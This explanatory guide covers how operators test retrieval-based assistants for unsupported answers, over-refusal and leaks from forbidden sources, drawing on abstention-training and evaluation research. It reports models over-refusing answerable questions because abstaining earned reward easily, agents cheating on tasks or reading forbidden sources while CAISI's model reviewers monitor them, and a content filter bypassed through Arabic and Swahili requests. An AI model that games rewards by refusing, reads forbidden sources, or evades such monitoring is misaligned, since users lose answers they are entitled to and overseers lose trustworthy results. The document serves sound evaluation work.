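- Coverage. RINSE cuts the question into short overlapping pieces and checks how well some passage matches each piece.
- A possible answer. A small reading model looks for any stretch of text that it prefers to the option "no answer".
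- The passages taken together. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the question with the five most relevant passages, and RINSE measures whether the model's internal state resembles the states that sufficient evidence produced in training.

Larger sets of passages tend to get higher scores, so RINSE corrects each signal for the number of passages before adding the signals with equal weights. In the leave example, "16 weeks" could easily satisfy the second signal. The coverage signal is more likely to catch the gap, because nothing on the page matches "part-time employees" well.

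To test RINSE, Chen and colleagues paired cases with sufficient and insufficient evidence and counted how often the scorer ranked the sufficient one higher. Guessing would score 0.5. RINSE averaged 0.837 across six datasets, compared with 0.746 for the best of ten earlier methods and 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model given Joren and colleagues' prompt. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-6 Luna because it could only label each case yes or no. It gave both cases the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and each tie counted as half a success. When the passages came from real search methods, RINSE scored only slightly higher than GPT-6 Luna, 0.813 to 0.800.

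RINSE did worst on SQuAD 2.0, scoring 0.684 to GPT-6 Luna's 0.799. For this dataset, people read a passage and wrote questions that it seems to answer but doesn't, often reusing its vocabulary. The leave question resembles these, so an operator worried about such questions may do better to pay for the larger model.

RINSE's advantage is speed. It takes 36.5 milliseconds for a typical question, less than any of the 12 small models in the same study took to write a short answer. About one question in twenty, however, takes more than 600 milliseconds.

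A scorer that ranks cases well can still be poor at deciding which questions a model should answer. When Chen and colleagues set a cut-off and let RINSE decide whether to call those 12 models, the models still answered 51.1% of the questions that lacked sufficient evidence, down from 63.6%. They also answered fewer of the questions that had sufficient evidence, 78.3% instead of 86.1%. If 100 of a company's 1,000 questions lacked sufficient evidence, this cut-off would prevent about 12 unsupported answers and block about 70 supported ones. It would make more sense to use a low score to trigger another search, since a false alarm would then cause only a short delay.

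All of these checks would still accept the old handbook, because they test only whether the evidence is complete.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

A system that refuses to answer whenever the context is insufficient loses some correct answers, because models can sometimes answer from what they learned in training. Joren and colleagues therefore combined a label for whether the context is sufficient with the model's confidence, in a method they call selective generation.

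The researchers measured confidence in two ways. They asked the commercial models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. With the open model Gemma, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether an answer was right. They then trained a simple statistical model (logistic regression) to predict errors from the confidence and the sufficiency label. The system abstains when the predicted chance of error passes a cut-off, which the operator can move without retraining the language model.

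To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an assistant receives 100 questions. It has sufficient context for 60 and would answer 54 of them correctly. It lacks sufficient context for the other 40 and would answer 16 of them correctly, including 11 of the 15 in this group that it is most confident about.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Coverage (share answered) | Selective accuracy (share of answers that are right) |
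|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 100% | 70% |
| Answer only with sufficient context | 54 | 6 | 60% | 90% |
| Also answer the 15 most confident of the rest | 65 | 10 | 75% | 86.7% |

The strict policy removes 24 wrong answers but also loses 16 right ones. The mixed policy recovers 11 of those right answers but adds four wrong ones. Which policy is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, the mixed policy scores 55 points and the strict policy 48. If each cancels out three, the strict policy scores 36 and the mixed policy 35, because the mixed policy's 15 extra answers are right only 73% of the time and would need to be right 75% of the time to break even.

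In Joren and colleagues' tests, adding the sufficiency label to confidence raised selective accuracy by 2% to 10%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require combining facts from Wikipedia, the gain was more than 10% for Gemma when it answered only its safest questions, and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of them. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got 18.4% of questions right, adding the label produced no gain.

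These gains are in accuracy, not in support from documents. They are unlikely to extend to questions about one company's leave policy, which the model won't have learned in training. An operator who wants answers only from company documents should choose the strict policy, and could still use confidence to withhold some of the six remaining wrong answers.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also try to train the model itself to decide when to abstain. Joren and colleagues trained two small models on 2,000 questions, after changing the target answer to "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. This did not make the models more cautious than before. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 53.6% of MuSiQue questions before training but only 38.8% afterwards, and its wrong answers rose from 26.8% to 36.2%. Training with no "I don't know" examples lowered abstention further, to 31.4%,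 so the 400 examples only partly offset the effect of the 1,600 that trained the model to answer.

Several methods from 2026 use more elaborate rewards. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model in stages. The model earns 0.5 points for using the required format and another point for correctly judging whether the passages are sufficient. If they are, it can earn more by quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer. If they aren't, it should warn that the evidence is insufficient. It may still offer a best guess from memory, but the guess earns no points.

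To create the training data, the researchers ran several search methods on each question, then added or removed supporting passages while keeping the total number of passages fixed. The table shows the share of questions that two models handled correctly before and after training, as judged by an AI. For unanswerable questions, the correct response was to signal that the evidence was insufficient. QASPER contains questions about research papers.

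| Model and test | Answerable, before | Answerable, after | Unanswerable, before | Unanswerable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.8% | 74.3% | 42.2% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6% | 70.1% | 30.7% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% | 91.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 44.6% |

On QASPER, both models became much better at signalling gaps and lost little on answerable questions. On HotpotQA, Llama refused far too often before training. Training fixed that, but the model then missed more than half of the real gaps. A Qwen3-4B model trained with a rival method, TrustAlign, made the opposite error. It signalled the gap in 96.6% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions but answered only 11.5% of the answerable ones correctly.

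Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, vary the reward with the model's confidence c, which is the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens in its answer:

- a right answer earns 1 − 0.5 × (1 − c)²
- a wrong answer earns −1 − 0.5 × c²

A wrong answer with 90% confidence therefore scores about −1.41, and one with 30% confidence about −1.05. The reward for abstaining depends on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. If most of the attempts that gave an answer were wrong, abstaining earns up to 0.5 points. If most were right, it can lose up to 0.5 points, a penalty meant to discourage over-refusal.

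Zhang and colleagues don't report over-refusal directly, but their other scores reveal how many questions each model answered. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the scores imply these results per 100 questions:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain when unsure, no training | 27 | 37 | 36 |
| TruthRL, an earlier method with fixed rewards | 34 | 19 | 47 |
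| CalibraRL | 27 | 12 | 61 |

CalibraRL gave two-thirds fewer wrong answers than the untrained model and almost as many right ones. Compared with TruthRL, it gave seven fewer wrong answers but also seven fewer right ones, so its higher selective accuracy (69% against 63%) came from answering less. CalibraRL did better with a Qwen model on TriviaQA, where both methods answered about 79% of questions and CalibraRL got about 63 per 100 right, against 60 for TruthRL. Across both models and three datasets, CalibraRL also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 30.8%.

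*ERA* (Shin, Cha et al., 2026) sorts training questions into four groups by whether the model can answer from memory and whether the passages contain the answer. Training teaches the model to prefer the right answer if either source has it, and "I don't know" only if neither does. When neither does, even the right answer counts as a bad response, because it could only be a lucky guess. *ERA* also estimates how strongly memory and passages conflict, and gives more weight to examples where the conflict is clear.

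On a combined score for answering and abstaining, ERA reached 0.604 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.524 for DTA, an earlier method that uses the same four groups. Still, about half of the Llama model's abstentions were on questions that its memory or the passages could have answered. With a Qwen model, the share was about 29%, but that model abstained on only 41% of the questions where it should have. On a separate test about events from 2010 to 2025, DTA abstained almost indiscriminately, and ERA's score for answering was twice as high as DTA's.

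### The limits of the model or the limits of the evidence?

Chen and colleagues object that abstention training usually teaches a model to recognize the limits of its own knowledge rather than gaps in the retrieved evidence. If the reward depends on whether the answer is right, a model does well by answering the questions it knows and abstaining on the rest, whatever passages it receives. That strategy works only when the model's knowledge matches the documents, and companies use retrieval because it often doesn't.

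The objection applies most clearly to ERA, which is designed to reward an answer from memory when the search has failed. This suits a general assistant, but it would train the wrong behaviour for a company that wants answers only from its own documents. CalibraRL has the same problem, since an answer from memory earns the full reward if it is right. Chen and colleagues also include GRACE in their criticism, but the objection fits it less well because its reward for judging sufficiency depends on whether the supporting passages are present, and a correct guess without them earns nothing extra.

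Chen and colleagues' evidence comes from NeoQA, a dataset of invented news that no model could have memorised. Four methods that judge the evidence from a generated answer, for example by the model's confidence in it, scored between 0.503 and 0.520, barely better than chance, while RINSE scored 0.773. A model's confidence in an answer can therefore be nearly useless for detecting missing evidence. But the four methods used a small model without abstention training, so the result doesn't show how they would do with a model trained to abstain.

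Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, designed their training so that only the evidence can explain when to abstain. The model sees each question with three contexts:

- the supporting documents, with the right answer as the target
- the same documents plus misleading ones, again with the right answer as the target
- only the misleading documents, with "Insufficient information." as the target

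The model's knowledge of the subject is the same in all three cases, so it can't succeed by learning which questions it knows. Training minimises the sum

L = ℓ(answer | support) + ℓ(answer | support and distractors) + 0.5 × ℓ(abstention | distractors),

where ℓ is larger the less probability the model gives to the target text. Without the last term, nothing in the training determines what the model should do when support is missing. The middle term discourages it from refusing just because two documents disagree.

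Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 2,150 such triplets and tested it on 863 other questions, each with and without supporting documents. When the documents were missing, the model answered every question if trained without the last term and none if trained with it. Accuracy on supported questions was 66.1% in both versions, and the model almost never refused to answer them. Llama and Mistral models showed the same pattern.

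The choice of misleading documents was essential. When the researchers replaced them with documents about unrelated questions, the model still answered 66.6% of the unsupported questions, and 99.2% of those on TriviaQA. A plain instruction to abstain also failed on TriviaQA, where the model answered 99.6% of the unsupported questions, although it answered only 7% to 17% on three other datasets. Li and colleagues point out that memorised answers are most available for trivia questions. This supports Chen and colleagues' concern that a model can answer from what it already knows when the evidence is missing.

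The figure of zero applies only when the search misses all the supporting documents. The result was similar with a different search method, where the model answered 0.1% of unsupported questions. But when the context included one supporting document but not the others it needed, the model answered 83.1% of the time. In three further sets, where the wording of the context left the answer unsupported, it answered between 76.5% and 99.3% of the time. The page on full-time leave is closer to these cases than to a search that missed everything, so this training might well not prevent the answer "16 weeks".

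The matched design therefore answers the objection in principle, but the model learned to recognise failed searches rather than insufficient evidence in general. Chen and colleagues' practical objections also remain. Developers have to repeat this training for every new model, later training can erode it, and customers who can only use a closed model through an online service can't change its training objective.

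Training on missing evidence can also make a model reject good evidence that looks messy. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained a system with two roles, one that searches and one that answers or abstains. They found that the answering role could earn rewards more easily by abstaining than by finding the right answer in a difficult set of passages. They therefore added irrelevant documents to some sets that contained enough evidence and still required an answer. Without these examples, the system refused more answerable questions during training, and its final accuracy averaged 2.6 points lower across seven tests, even though those tests didn't allow it to abstain. Park and colleagues suggest that an abstention could also trigger another search or a request for the user's help.

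### Checking each claim afterwards

A check on the finished answer can catch a model that ignored a gap. *WinSyn* (2026), an automated pipeline for evaluating question answering in organisations, includes a typical prompt for this. A second model breaks the answer into individual claims, looks for evidence for each in the retrieved passages, and marks it as supported, partially supported or unsupported. The score is

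(supported claims + 0.5 × partially supported claims) ÷ all claims.

Suppose the assistant tells the employee that the company offers parental leave, that full-time staff get 16 weeks, that staff must apply in writing, and that part-time staff also get 16 weeks. The page supports only the first three claims. If the checker marks the last one unsupported, the answer scores 0.75. If it marks that claim partly supported because the page is about leave, the score rises to 0.875. Both scores are high, even though the employee asked only about part-time staff and the page gives no basis for that claim. An operator should therefore act on individual unsupported claims rather than the average score.

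The prompt in *WinSyn* also instructs the checker to accept common knowledge as supported. This avoids flagging obvious statements, but it can also let through claims that come from training memory rather than the retrieved sources. For example, a checker might accept "12 weeks" because the American legal minimum is widely known.

A claim can also pass because the wrong source supports it. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) measures faithfulness against the sources a system cites, and warns that a system can score well while citing the wrong ones. For example, "six weeks" would get full marks if the system cited the old handbook. The paper therefore multiplies faithfulness by the share of the correct sources that the system cited. This works in a test, but it requires a list of correct sources, which a live system doesn't have.

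The main weakness of checking an answer claim by claim is that it misses what the answer leaves out. If the assistant replied only that full-time staff get 16 weeks, it would get a perfect score even though it never said that it had found nothing about part-time staff.

Such scores can even favour models that say less. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) shows this with Formula 1 races, where public timing data let researchers list every fact relevant to a decision, such as the laps on which a car made a pit stop. Among the leading models, the one with the highest share of supported claims covered only 46% of the relevant facts. The models' ranking changed when the score also required coverage, and the same happened with weather data.

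Omissions matter most in fields such as medicine. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) compared answers with a list of statements that a complete answer must contain. When the search found the evidence for a statement and the model cited it, retrieval raised the share of these statements in GPT-4o's answers from 63.7% to 66.8%. When the search didn't find the evidence, the share fell from 58.1% to 56.4% for GPT-4o and from 46.7% to 39.4% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The models apparently left out things they had mentioned when answering without documents. An operator who wants answers only from documents may welcome that, but the reader still needs to know that something is missing.

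Telling a checker to look for omissions can help, but just allowing it to report them may not. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a checker that compared AI-written clinical notes with consultation transcripts. The checker's original prompt included an instruction to ignore omissions. Deleting that instruction did not improve the checker and may have made it slightly worse. It improved only when the researchers explicitly told it to look for missing information.

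Another approach starts from the source material instead of the answer. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes a method that generates questions about the facts in a set of texts, answers each question once from the texts and once from the model's output, and compares the results. A fact that appears only in the texts is a possible omission. But the method can only detect missing facts if the texts contain them. If the search never returned the page on part-time leave, finding the gap requires checking whether the answer deals with every part of the employee's question.

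### What a good partial answer includes

A system that detects a gap also has to describe it usefully. The fixed reply in Li and colleagues' training, "Insufficient information," is honest, but it leaves out the 16 weeks and doesn't identify what is missing. A better reply to the employee would be: "The current policy gives full-time employees 16 weeks of parental leave. I searched the personnel policies and the benefits pages but found no rule for part-time employees."

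The first sentence reports what the assistant found and should link to the page and keep the qualifier "full-time". If the assistant had found two conflicting rules, it should have given both, with their dates.

The second sentence identifies the gap in the terms of the question. "I found no rule" is also more accurate than "there is no rule", since the missing page exists but the search didn't return it. A warning that the answer may be incomplete would be less helpful, because the employee wouldn't know which part to check.

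The third sentence lets her judge how much the failed search means. If the list doesn't include the site where the company keeps its part-time contracts, she knows where to look next. The software should write this list from its record of the searches, because agents' accounts of what they did can be unreliable. It should name only places she is allowed to know about, since even the title of a restricted folder could reveal something.

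Whether the assistant should add a guess depends on the subject. Of these training methods, GRACE comes closest to allowing a partial answer. Its format requires either quoted evidence or a warning, and allows a best guess after the warning. A guess is reasonable for a trivia question, where the model's memory may well be right and a mistake would do little harm. For the leave policy, the model has no relevant memory, and the employee might remember "probably 16 weeks" and forget the warning. The assistant would help her more by searching again for "part-time" or by giving her a contact in the personnel department.

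## How can an operator test for both failures?

An operator can test for both failures by creating situations where it already knows the right response. To test whether the assistant retrieves from unintended sources, the operator can put harmless documents in places the assistant shouldn't read and ask about their contents. To test whether it answers from incomplete evidence, the operator can remove the evidence for questions the assistant normally answers and check whether it declines to answer. The operator should run both tests after any change to the system, because a change that improves one result can worsen the other.

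### Planting documents the assistant should not use

A planted test document contains an invented fact that appears nowhere else, such as "The Brackwater depot has 417 spare chairs." If the assistant answers "417", it has used that document. The fact should be too specific to guess and harmless if it leaks. A test could follow these steps:

1. List every place the assistant should not read, including each restricted folder and site, each sensitivity label and each mail folder. Archives, drafts and attachments are easy to forget.
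2. Put a document in each place, with a different name and number in each, so that a leaked number identifies the control that failed.
3. Put similar documents where the assistant is allowed to read, as a comparison.
4. Wait for the index and the rules to update, which can take hours or, on a very large site, more than a week.
5. Ask about each document from several accounts: an ordinary employee, a manager, an outside guest and someone who recently lost access. Ask directly, then vaguely, then with follow-up questions.
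6. Record whether each fact appeared in the retrieved passages, the answer or the citations.
7. Repeat the test after every change to the model, the search or the permissions. Repeat it on a fixed schedule too, because a supplier may change its product without notice.

An assistant may fail to mention a forbidden document only because its search missed it, which is why step 3 includes comparison documents. VentureBeat, which recommends a test like this for Copilot every month, states that "the only proof is a failed retrieval attempt", but a failed attempt proves little unless the assistant can find a similar document that it is allowed to use. *Protection Is Not One Event* describes this problem in an experiment on reconstructing clinical notes from their vectors. The attack recovered almost nothing even from unprotected notes, because the tool handled medical text badly, so a low score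 with the protection switched on was no evidence that the protection worked.

The Copilot fault of early 2026 shows why every folder needs its own document. An administrator could have created four messages in a test account, each about a different invented depot, and asked Copilot how many chairs each depot had.

| Test message | Correct result | Likely result during the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox, labelled "Confidential", 417 chairs | Number withheld | Number withheld |
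| Sent Items, labelled "Confidential", 582 chairs | Number withheld | "582" |
| Drafts, labelled "Confidential", 639 chairs | Number withheld | "639" |
| Sent Items, no label, 264 chairs | "264" | "264" |

An administrator who tested only the inbox would have concluded that the rule worked. The second and third messages would have exposed the fault, and the fourth would have confirmed that Copilot could find messages in Sent Items.

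The tester should look for the planted fact, not the document's exact wording. In an experiment in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a filter that checked for copied runs of eight words stopped all copying of 20-token passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt them along the way still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The survey also cites a filter that blocked English requests for protected content but leaked some in response to Arabic (7.5%) and Swahili (17.5%) requests. A multinational company should therefore test in each language its staff use.

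An operator that can see the retrieved passages should check them as well as the answers. A model may receive a forbidden fact and leave it out of one answer, then include it in the next. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) made this check on a system that stores information for several users. Without permission filtering, 82% of 100,000 contexts contained at least one forbidden item, compared with none of 200,000 when the system filtered before ranking. Customers of a commercial assistant often can't see its context, so they have to rely on answers, citations and whatever logs the supplier provides.

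The same method can test whether the assistant uses sources that are unsuitable but not secret. The operator can plant two editions of an invented policy, one marked as superseded, with a different number in each. To test a web filter, the operator can ask about a fact that appears only on a blocked site and check which addresses the assistant opened.

### Removing the evidence

To test how the assistant handles gaps in the evidence, the operator starts with real questions that the assistant answers correctly and notes which passages support each answer. The operator then changes those passages in a test copy of the index and asks the questions again. The test should also include questions whose evidence is unchanged, because otherwise an assistant that refuses every question would get a perfect score.

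Chen and colleagues describe three ways to construct such a test, using the question about the director of *Parasite*.

| Version | Question | Passages supplied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | When was the director born? | Bong Joon-ho directed the film; he was born in 1969 | Nothing |
| Deletion | When was the director born? | Bong Joon-ho directed the film | His birth year |
| Substitution | When was the director born? | Bong Joon-ho directed the film; it won an award in 2019 | His birth year |
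| Question swap | Where was the director born? | Bong Joon-ho directed the film; he was born in 1969 | His birthplace |

If the operator removes the page on part-time leave from a working system's index, a vector search usually still returns the same number of passages, with the next nearest one taking the page's place. This makes the test realistic, since the assistant would retrieve the same replacement if the page were missing. But the operator has to remove every copy of the answer, including any in emails and slides, or the assistant may answer correctly from a remaining copy and appear to fail.

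Operators should also remove facts that connect one passage to another. In the *Parasite* example, an operator would keep Bong's birth year but remove the passage that names him as the director. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that combine two facts. Models detected this kind of gap less reliably than a missing answer, so a test that removes only the final answer would miss this weakness. When models failed to abstain, they usually gave the answer that would have been right with complete evidence (69.7% to 90.7% of errors, depending on the model).

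### Tests that a model can pass without understanding

A system can pass a badly built test without detecting that evidence is missing. Chen and colleagues' word-counting check, for example, flagged nearly all the unanswerable questions about unrelated subjects, but did little better than chance on those that people had written about the passage itself. In a test on a leave policy, "What is the boiling point of tungsten?" would therefore be nearly useless. "How many weeks of parental leave do agency workers get?" would be much better, if the policy doesn't mention agency workers.

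Substitution can leave a similar clue. In Chen and colleagues' version of HotpotQA, the replacement passage typically contained 4.6% of the question's words, weighted so that rarer words counted more, compared with 44.8% for the passage it replaced. A program that used only the lowest share found in any passage scored 0.941 at telling the two versions apart, where guessing would score 0.5. After they added the same 20 passages to both versions, its score fell to 0.510. But another program, given only the passages and not the question, still scored 0.743, so other clues remained.

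An operator can do a simple version of this audit in a spreadsheet by counting the passages in each case, calculating the share of the question's words that they contain, and checking whether either number separates the two groups. If one does, the operator should replace the easiest cases with questions that reuse the documents' vocabulary. The audit won't find every clue, but it should catch the ones that make a weak system look careful.

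### Using facts the model cannot have memorised

Invented facts are a better test of whether an answer came from the documents, because a model may already know public ones. An operator could add a page about a fictional benefit called "Alder leave" that gives staff 17 days off, ask about it, then remove the page and ask again. If the assistant still gives a number, it is guessing or reading a copy that the operator forgot to remove.

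Glockner and colleagues built a set of invented news in this way, with 15 storylines of ten events each and 1,800 articles. They checked the invented names against Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones. They also generated several incompatible continuations for each story and picked one at random, so that the plot would not simply follow real events under new names.

Very recent facts can also work, but only for a while. When GPT-4 Turbo took weekly news quizzes without any documents, it did better on older quizzes, whose answers had probably entered its training data. An operator who uses recent news therefore has to write new questions for each new model.

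Models can still guess some invented facts. Without any articles, GPT-4 Turbo chose the right one of four answers to 53.6% of *NeoQA*'s two-fact questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. On questions about the time between two events, it scored 24.4%. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues in the questions and suspect that a model can predict the choices of a similar model used to write the test. An operator should therefore ask the model every question once with no documents and drop those it answers correctly. Open questions whose answers are arbitrary numbers, such as 17 days, are harder to guess than multiple-choice ones.

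### Reviewing what agents did

To review an agent's work, the operator needs a log of every search, every page or file the agent opened, and every command it ran. The log should include sources the agent read but didn't cite, along with the account and model version.

Successful runs need as much review as failed ones, because an agent that finds the answer in a forbidden place will usually pass. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling both passes and failures. It also suggests examining successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. In the earlier sales-figure example, a run that finished without opening most of the invoices would deserve a close look.

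CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, uses language models to review its logs because reading every one by hand would take too long. Each model receives the log, the task's score, a list of known ways to cheat and the intended solution (NIST, 2025). It reports any suspected cheating, with a confidence score from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averages the scores from several models, and its published results include only cases that averaged at least 5.

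CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search or every success that differed from the intended solution. People then checked the flagged cases and refined the rules. Starting with broad rules makes sense for rare behaviour because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case that the reviewer missed.

The agent also needs clear rules, or its reviewers can't tell a violation from normal work. In one hacking test, CAISI prohibited agents from looking up additional details about a software flaw, even though it thought it was reasonable for them to download the program's source code. It rewrote the rule to allow the source code and prohibit published analyses of the flaw. According to NIST, clearer instructions like this also reduced false alarms from the reviewing models. For the sales task, the instruction could be: "Use the invoices and the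 price list. Do not open the finance team's reports." If an agent breaks such a rule, the operator should count the run as a failure, even if the figure is right.

### Which figures to report

A single accuracy score can hide both failures, so an operator should report five figures:

- Leak rate: the share of trials in which material from a forbidden or otherwise unintended source reached the answer. If the operator can see the context, it should report a separate rate for that.
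- Unsupported-answer rate: the share of questions without sufficient evidence that the assistant answered anyway.
- Over-refusal rate: the share of questions with sufficient evidence on which it abstained.
- Coverage: the share of all questions that it answered.
- Selective accuracy: the share of those answers that were correct.

Suppose a test has 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 100 without. The assistant answers 270 of the 300, 256 of them correctly, and 20 of the 100. Its over-refusal rate is 30/300, or 10%, and its unsupported-answer rate is 20/100, or 20%. Coverage is 290/400, or 72.5%. If all 20 unsupported answers are wrong, selective accuracy is 256/290, or 88.3%. If nine of them happen to be right, it rises to 91.4%, although the assistant has behaved no better. The operator should decide before the test whether an unsupported answer that happens to be right counts as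 correct.

Coverage and selective accuracy also depend on the mix of questions. If only 5% of real questions lack evidence, the same assistant would have 86.5% coverage and about 94% selective accuracy, assuming its unsupported answers are all wrong. The unsupported-answer and over-refusal rates would stay the same, which makes them better for comparing two versions of a system.

Glockner and colleagues score a model as 2au/(a + u), where a is the share of answerable questions it gets right and u is the share of unanswerable ones on which it abstains. A model with a = 90% and u = 10% scores 18%, whereas a plain average would give it 50%. A model therefore can't score well by always answering or always refusing. But the formula treats both errors as equally bad, and few operators would want the same weighting for medical advice as for canteen menus.

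### How many trials are enough?

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

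| Trials, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If some trials fail, the range of plausible failure rates is wider than many people expect. With 12 failures in 300 trials, the measured rate is 4%, but the true rate could be from about 2.3% to 6.9%. An update that appears to lower the rate from 4% to 3% may therefore have changed nothing.

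The trials also have to be independent and representative. Asking about one planted document in 300 different ways tests only one location and reveals little about the others. Many permission errors are systematic, so a rule that fails in Sent Items may fail there nearly every time and never fail in the inbox. During the Copilot fault, Copilot would have passed 300 tests on inbox messages, and the rule of three would have suggested a leak rate below 1%. For forbidden sources, it is therefore better to spread 300 questions across 100 locations than across three. Unsupported answers vary more from question to question, so testing for them requires many different questions.

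To compare two versions, the operator should give both the same questions and count how many results improved and how many got worse. NIST's report AI 800-3 goes further and recommends statistical models called generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs). NIST tried GLMMs on results from 22 leading language models and found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

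### Errors by automatic graders

A text search can find a planted number in thousands of answers, but a person should also look for paraphrases such as "just over 400 chairs". Abstentions are harder to recognise. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by searching agents' logs for words such as "sorry" and "not able", but found that models also refused in other words. A grader also has to accept a good partial answer.

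Many operators will use a language model as the grader, and even a fairly accurate grader can badly mismeasure a low failure rate. Suppose 1,000 questions lack evidence and the assistant answers 40 of them, a true failure rate of 4%. The grader catches 90% of those answers but also wrongly flags 5% of the 960 abstentions. The reported failure rate is then 8.4%, made up of 36 real failures and 48 false ones. If an update halves the true rate to 2%, the reported rate falls only to 6.7%, a drop of about a fifth.

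If the operator knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Here, (8.4% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) gives 4%. To estimate those error rates, people have to label a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. Dubois and colleagues stress that the sample should include answers the grader did not flag, because any failures it missed will be among them. They also warn that graders can favour longer answers and answers from similar models, and they advise rechecking a grader whenever its underlying model changes. Asking the grader to quote the text behind each verdict makes false alarms easier to spot.

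### Monitoring after release

Tests before release can't cover every document that staff will add or every question they will ask. The operator should keep its planted documents in place and rerun the test questions automatically. Each week, someone should also compare a random sample of real answers with the passages behind them. The sample should include abstentions so that reviewers can notice over-refusal. User complaints are a poor substitute for this review because users seldom know that a page is missing.

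A change in the abstention rate is a useful warning, but it can have more than one cause. If the rate drops by half after an update, the search may have improved or the model may have started guessing. An operator can tell which only by reviewing the answers.

Markers in documents can also raise an alarm during live use. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) introduces CanaryRAG, which inserts special tokens into retrieved documents to detect attempts to extract them. It greatly reduced extraction in the researchers' tests, with little effect on speed or normal answers. But they designed it to stop large-scale copying of a collection, and they don't guarantee that it protects any single fact. One leaked salary could cause serious harm, so this kind of alarm can't replace permission tests.

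### What official guidance covers

Official guidance supports much of this procedure, but the guidance is mostly voluntary and leaves many details to the operator. The closest match is the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It covers tests of whole applications and of components such as retrieval. These include tests for leaks of sensitive data, for excessive caution, and for whether an assistant can respond to questions outside its subject without inventing anything. IMDA points out that public benchmarks can't test for data leakage because the sensitive data differ in every organisation, a problem that planted documents solve.

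IMDA treats inaccuracy and data leakage as separate risks, as does OWASP, a software security non-profit. OWASP's testing guide has separate tests for leaks of sensitive data and for hallucinations, and its 2026 list of the ten main risks also lists disclosure and misinformation separately, according to SC Media. Some uses of unintended sources fit neither category well. For example, if an agent copies the finance team's correct sales figure instead of recalculating it, the answer is accurate and may reveal nothing secret. Separate tests can also miss a trade-off, for example if one team approves a new exclusion and nobody reruns the questions that relied on the excluded evidence.

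OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* warns that a shared database may return one group's data to another, and recommends a database that enforces permissions. The operator still has to test whether those permissions work.

American guidance is more general. NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of practices for testing language models with benchmarks. A benchmark of the model alone doesn't test the search, permissions and documents that a company's assistant also depends on. In August, NIST published a draft method for organisations that want to design their own assessments, according to ANSI (2026), the American standards institute. The method has four stages and can apply to many kinds of AI, including agents. By contrast, Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes designing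 new tests, interpreting results and testing agents.

*RAG grounding failures*, from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, links unsupported answers to specific controls, including testing before release, retesting after significant changes, and logging at every layer of the system. It also lists an easily overlooked failure, in which an answer leaves out a document's caveat because the caveat didn't fit into the model's context. An operator can test for this by planting a long policy whose last paragraph contains an exception.

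IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a medical assistant needs to be more accurate than one that handles general customer enquiries. Each operator therefore has to choose its own limits, preferably before it sees the results. For example, it might stop a release if a single salary file leaks. It might also accept a 5% rate of unsupported answers for questions about meeting rooms, but not for questions about medication.
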